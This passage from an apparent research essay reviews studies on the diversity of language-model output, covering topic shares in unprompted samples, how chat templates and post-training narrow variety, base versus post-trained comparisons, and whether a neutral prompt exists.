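All of these figures depend on how finely the researcher sorts the samples. Suppose the voice with a 50% share is "blogger", and a second researcher divides it equally into parents, travellers, cooks, gamers and gardeners. The effective number rises from 2.8 to 6.3 for the same samples. Finer sorting can also reverse a comparison between models. If one model writes only blogs, of ten equally common kinds, and another writes half news reports and half recipes, the second is more varied by genre (2 against 1), but the first is more varied by kind (10 against 2).

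The boundaries between voices aren't obvious. Minder and colleagues point out that someone can write formally at work and casually with friends while keeping the same persona. A researcher who sorts text by register would count that person as two voices.

Varied answers don't prove that there are many speakers, either. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used each language model to simulate 150 people and asked each simulated person twice for the colour they associated with a word. If one simulated person's two answers differ as much as the answers of two different simulated people, the model may be producing the same inconsistent speaker 150 times. Human participants agreed with themselves more than with one another. A study of default voices could use this test by continuing the same opening several times and checking whether the speaker's traits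 stay the same.

Small samples make any model's range of voices look narrower than it is. A voice that appears in 0.1% of outputs will be missing from more than a third of batches of 1,000 samples.

### What post-trained models write about when nobody gives them a topic

The 256,000 texts that Kwon and Zou collected give some idea of how widely topics are spread, but they have two important limits here. All sixteen models were post-trained, so the results are not the priors of base models. The labels also record topics, not speakers, so a text labelled "mathematics" could be a lecture, a pupil's complaint or an exam paper.

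Each model generated 16,000 texts, up to 4,096 tokens long, from the 36 neutral openers without a chat template. Kwon and Zou sampled at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, which may have removed some rare kinds of text. They shortened any text that began to repeat itself and dropped the 3.8% of samples that the labelling model could not classify. The remaining samples included 123 topics with at least 50 samples each.

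| | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Mathematics and programming | 51.7% | 19.9% | lowest of the four | 22.7% |
| Religion | under 0.05% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Programming texts at advanced or expert level | 68.2% | 56.4% | 27.6% | 35.7% |
| Average length of a repeated phrase, in characters | 42 | 143 | 218 | 250 |
| Looping texts with polite chatbot phrases | 26.9% | 0.6% | 14.6% | 27.8% |

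GPT-OSS's technical texts were split fairly evenly between programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%). Llama's leading arts topics after literature were psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). The families also differed within topics. Qwen's texts on education were often exam questions. In texts about programming, GPT-OSS favoured algorithm design, Llama and Qwen favoured Python, and DeepSeek favoured Fortran.

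Kwon and Zou don't report an effective number of topics, but the topic shares they give let us estimate its limits. Llama's most common topic had only 9.1% of the texts, so its effective number must be at least 11. GPT-OSS's can't be much above 29, even if the other 121 topics had split the rest of its output equally. The split was clearly uneven, since religion and law hardly appeared.

A topic can be rare in these samples without the model being bad at it. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, yet Kwon and Zou say its results on legal benchmarks are not necessarily worse than other models'.

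One of the sixteen models had labelled the texts, so Kwon and Zou checked for bias by having a Claude model and a Gemini model relabel 32,768 of them. Each pair of labellers agreed on 72% to 75% of these texts, and all three agreed on 63%. Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring topics, such as medicine and biology. This disagreement is enough to shift an effective number but not to overturn the main result, because all three labellers put more than half of GPT-OSS's output in mathematics and programming.

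A simple classifier identified the model family behind a single text 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6% of the time. Always guessing Qwen would be right about 44% of the time, since seven of the sixteen models are Qwen models, and guessing the exact model at random would be right about 6% of the time. The classifier used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each text's meaning. Topic, language and layout could all have contributed to its accuracy, so the results don't show that each family has its own character.

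About 6.8% of the texts fell into loops, which Kwon and Zou define as a phrase of at least ten characters that repeats at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the text. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. The assistant's manner evidently survives without the chat template, since more than a quarter of the loops from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know". One GPT-OSS text kept repeating a message thanking an imaginary user and wishing them a fantastic day.

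### How much of the narrowing comes from the chat template

Removing the template makes a post-trained model's output more varied. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without it. They used nine tasks, including finishing stories, answering everyday questions and generating news, and sampled at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9. Output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons.

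The effect was sometimes very large. For Llama-3-8B, the entropy of the book titles was 1.49 with the template and 4.03 without it. If these figures use natural logarithms, the effective number of titles was about 4 with the template and about 56 without it. (The formula printed in the paper can't give values above 1, so the published figures are presumably plain entropies.) The four exceptions include Qwen2.5-7B's news and book titles, which were slightly more varied with the template.

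Yun and colleagues also tested changes to the template. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones made only a modest difference. Plain-text labels for the user and assistant still produced less variety than the bare request, so the layout of a conversation seems enough to cause some of the narrowing.

Post-training narrows the range of text a model is likely to produce, and a short piece of assistant-like text can do the same to a base model. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens at each step. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, it was two to five times as high for base models as for their post-trained versions. At the very start of a response, it could be as high as 12 for a base model, compared with 1.2 after post-training. Over five tokens, those rates would give about 250,000 possible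 openings and two or three, respectively. A base model's branching factor also dropped quickly when Yang and colleagues started its response with words an assistant would use, such as "Sure".

They infer that post-training mostly steers a model towards predictable paths that the base model already had. This fits the view that the assistant is a rather predictable voice within the base model's range. But the branching factor counts tokens rather than speakers, so a single chatty narrator with a large vocabulary would score higher than ten speakers who each read out a standard form.

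The best-known example of narrow output comes from asking models for a metaphor about time. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models and plotted their embeddings in two dimensions. The responses formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Kwon and Zou repeated the test on fourteen models with and without the template. Without it, the points were much more spread out, and the metaphors also included time as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

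Kwon and Zou's evidence that the template causes the narrowing is a plot and some examples, with no count of the metaphors. In a later re-analysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two-dimensional plots of this kind captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in their data. They also used a language model to label what time was compared to in 750 responses from fifteen Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. Time was compared to a currency in 4.1% of the responses and to a shadow in 0.9%. These responses were presumably generated with the usual chat format in place, so at least two of Kwon and Zou's four examples can appear without removing the template.

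The labels also contradict the description of two groups. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and weavers in 13.6%, behind sculptors and pickpockets. In 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of their models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Both sets had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones.

The effective number of metaphors depended on how they were counted. It was 6.23 when Schaeffer and colleagues counted every metaphor in every response, including 132 responses that offered several, but 1.86 among the 617 responses that settled on one. The river accounted for 85.1% of those 617 responses, though an effective number of 1.86 could by itself suggest two roughly equal metaphors.

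Jiang and colleagues' broader result needs a similar correction. Across 100 open-ended requests, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as describing time as a river and as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Neither study has a usable set of human responses, so it is unknown whether people would repeat themselves less.

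### Base models against their own post-trained versions

Comparing the same model before and after post-training reveals more about base models, provided that the earlier version really is one. Murthy and colleagues' study is evidence only about later stages of post-training. They compared five pairs of models and found that the "aligned" member of a pair usually simulated a less varied population of people. But four of the five "non-aligned" models had already learned to follow instructions. The fifth, Llama 2, was a true base model, and they left it out of the results because too many of its answers were invalid. They also found that hardly any model, aligned or not, matched the diversity of real people.

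In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions at two sizes. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model came fairly close to giving each number equally often. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and their answers were about ten times as far from an even spread, or more. Seven was also the base model's most common answer, so post-training apparently enlarged an existing preference.

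When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, some of the 70-billion-parameter post-trained versions had a more even spread than the base model because they avoided repeats. Truly random sequences of this kind most often have three repeats, as did the base model's, while the post-trained versions' sequences most often had none. An even spread can therefore result from avoiding repeats as well as from variety.

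The base model also did better in games that reward unpredictability. In a game with seven hiding places and a seeker who could see the model's probabilities, the larger base model won 75.5% of rounds, compared with 53.1% for the best of its post-trained versions.

The poems in the same study come closest to a test of voice. Human judges compared short poems on everyday subjects in four contests. They chose a poem by the base model as the most original in all four, but never as the most pleasant. Its winning poem about coffee mentioned adenosine, receptors and neurotransmitters, while the post-trained models wrote about rich aromas and the morning. The sample is small, with only five poems per model in each contest. The post-trained models also received their prompts in their usual template, so the study can't separate the effect of the template from that of the training.

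In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) sampled stories that began "Once upon a time" from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes, before and after post-training. A language model labelled each story's main character, location, genre, cultural setting and four other attributes, and the researchers averaged the entropies of the labels to measure variety. Variety increased with model size before post-training but decreased with size afterward, so the gap between the two versions was wider for larger models. Asking a post-trained model for several different stories at once narrowed the gap but did not close it.

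Their explanation uses the same kind of mixture as the account of default voices, in which a model, in effect, first selects content and then wording. Post-training examples are meant to teach the wording, but they also cover a narrow range of content, which the model also learns. In support of this, they found that models wrote less varied text when they fitted the post-training examples more closely or had seen more of them. When they trained models in a way that protected the original range of content, a 2.5-billion-parameter model regained about 85% of the lost variety in its stories.

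Olmo 3's developers released the model after each stage of training, so researchers can see where the loss of variety happens. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured variety as the average distance between the responses' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

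| Version | Training on example answers | Training on preferred and rejected answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the written-out reasoning of just two other models, and it lost most of its variety at once. The Instruct version started from the Think version's first stage, was then trained on a broader set of examples, and regained some of the variety. This would be hard to explain if training on examples always narrowed a model by a fixed amount, which suggests that the choice of examples causes much of the narrowing. Turning off the Think version's reasoning did not restore the variety.

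Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi score, which uses the similarity between texts to estimate how many are effectively distinct, without sorting them into categories. With 16 responses, the maximum is 16. The score averaged about 3.4 for the base model and 1.8 for the finished versions. For creative writing it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a judging model chose the post-trained stories more than 97% of the time.

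These figures probably understate the base model's normal range, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6, and the base model's recommended setting is 1. The result reverses if one measures variety in wording instead of meaning. In creative writing, the Think version scored 0.80 for variety of word sequences and the base model scored 0.23, possibly because the base model repeated itself at the low temperature.

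Some of a base model's variety comes from wrong answers. Where answers could be checked, Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety after post-training again, this time counting only correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so post-training had mostly reduced variety among correct answers. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety had been wrong code. No equivalent check exists for voices, because an empty prompt has no correct speaker.

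Two studies use conversations, which bear more directly on the range of speakers. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), base models wrote more varied continuations of Reddit discussions than their post-trained versions did, in every pair and on all three measures. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports that post-training typically raises a model's perplexity on what people wrote on Reddit by 50% to 100%. Base models are evidently much better at following many different people. But a Reddit thread already contains several speakers, so neither result shows which speakers a base model would produce with no thread to continue.

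In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) analysed 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 could take on fewer and fewer authorial perspectives. This older study is the only one designed to count implied authors, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current base models and their post-trained versions.

### A broad mixture or a few dominant voices

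The evidence on base models is consistent with two readings. A base model may be a broad mixture of speakers, none of which is more the model's own character than any other, or a few voices may dominate its output while many others each appear rarely.

Both readings can fit the same numbers. Suppose a model has 1,000 voices, and the second most common is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on, as is roughly true of words. The most common voice then has 13% of the samples and the top ten together have 39%, which sounds like dominance, yet the effective number of voices is about 180. Choosing between the readings requires deciding in advance what share would count as dominant.

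Several findings support the broad reading. Mansour and Heckel found that unprompted samples roughly reproduced the mix of sources in the training text, which has an enormous number of authors. The life stories that researchers have collected from base models feature many kinds of people. The story and Reddit comparisons also support this reading, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* names base models after this idea.

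The case for a dominant genre is stronger than the case for a dominant speaker. Several base models from 2024 leaned towards programming and exam-style questions, and mid-training has probably strengthened that tendency since. A third of such a model's samples could be exercises, which would make exercises a dominant genre by most standards. But an exercise hardly has a speaker, so the samples that do have one can still include a very broad range of people.

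The metaphor results come from post-trained models, although they seem to be the best evidence for a dominant choice with a long tail. The random-number results are a better guide to how the two stages are related. The base model's answers were widely spread with a slight peak at 7, and post-training made that peak much stronger. If voices follow the same pattern, a base model would mildly favour some of them, and the strong default that users notice in a chatbot would come mostly from post-training. Extending the pattern from numbers to voices is a guess, and a count of speakers in base-model samples could easily refute it.

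### Whether any prompt is neutral

Both readings require a single distribution of voices. One can object that each prompt gives its own distribution, since even the weakest prompts favour some kinds of text. Calling one of these distributions the model's prior then seems arbitrary.

Kwon and Zou's results partly support the objection, since the topics varied with the style of the opener. A set of 36 prompts with more article-like ones would have given different shares for every family.

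A result can be stable across many weak prompts even if none of them is neutral. Kwon and Zou split their prompts into two halves ten times and compared the topics from each half. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence was between 0.05 and 0.08 for each family, and the families kept their distinctive topic preferences. GPT-OSS's tendency to generate text about algorithms therefore cannot be due to a single odd phrase.

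However, each half had three prompts of every style, so the test shows only that the exact wording within a style matters little. The mix of styles could still matter. The divergences also limit how fine a difference the method can detect. The two GPT-OSS models differed by 0.06, and the two halves of the prompts differed by 0.075 for the same family. If both figures use the same labels, changing the prompts altered the topics at least as much as switching to a model six times the size.

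A stronger reply is that one can correct for what a prompt gives away. Bayes' rule works in both directions:

p(z) ∝ p(z | c) / p(c | z)

Here p(z | c) is the share of genre z among samples that follow the prompt c, and p(c | z) is how often texts of that genre open with those words. In the invented model from earlier, 45% of the samples that open with "I" are personal narratives, and a fifth of all personal narratives open that way. Dividing each genre's share by its chance of opening with "I", then rescaling so the shares sum to 100%, recovers the original 5% for personal narratives. A researcher with access to the training text could measure those chances directly.

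The correction fails for genres that the prompt almost rules out. Of 10,000 samples that open with "I", only about seven would be code. The count could easily be four or ten by chance, which would change the estimate of code's original share from the true 15% to 9% or 21%. Using several weak prompts that favour different genres would solve this, because each genre would be common after at least one of them.

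This also means an experiment could settle the objection. If a base model behaves like a mixture of sources, the corrected estimates from "I", "The" and a lone full stop should agree. If they differ by more than chance would explain, either the mixture account is wrong for that model or the categories are badly chosen, and the objection stands. Olmo 3 would suit this test too, but nobody appears to have run it.
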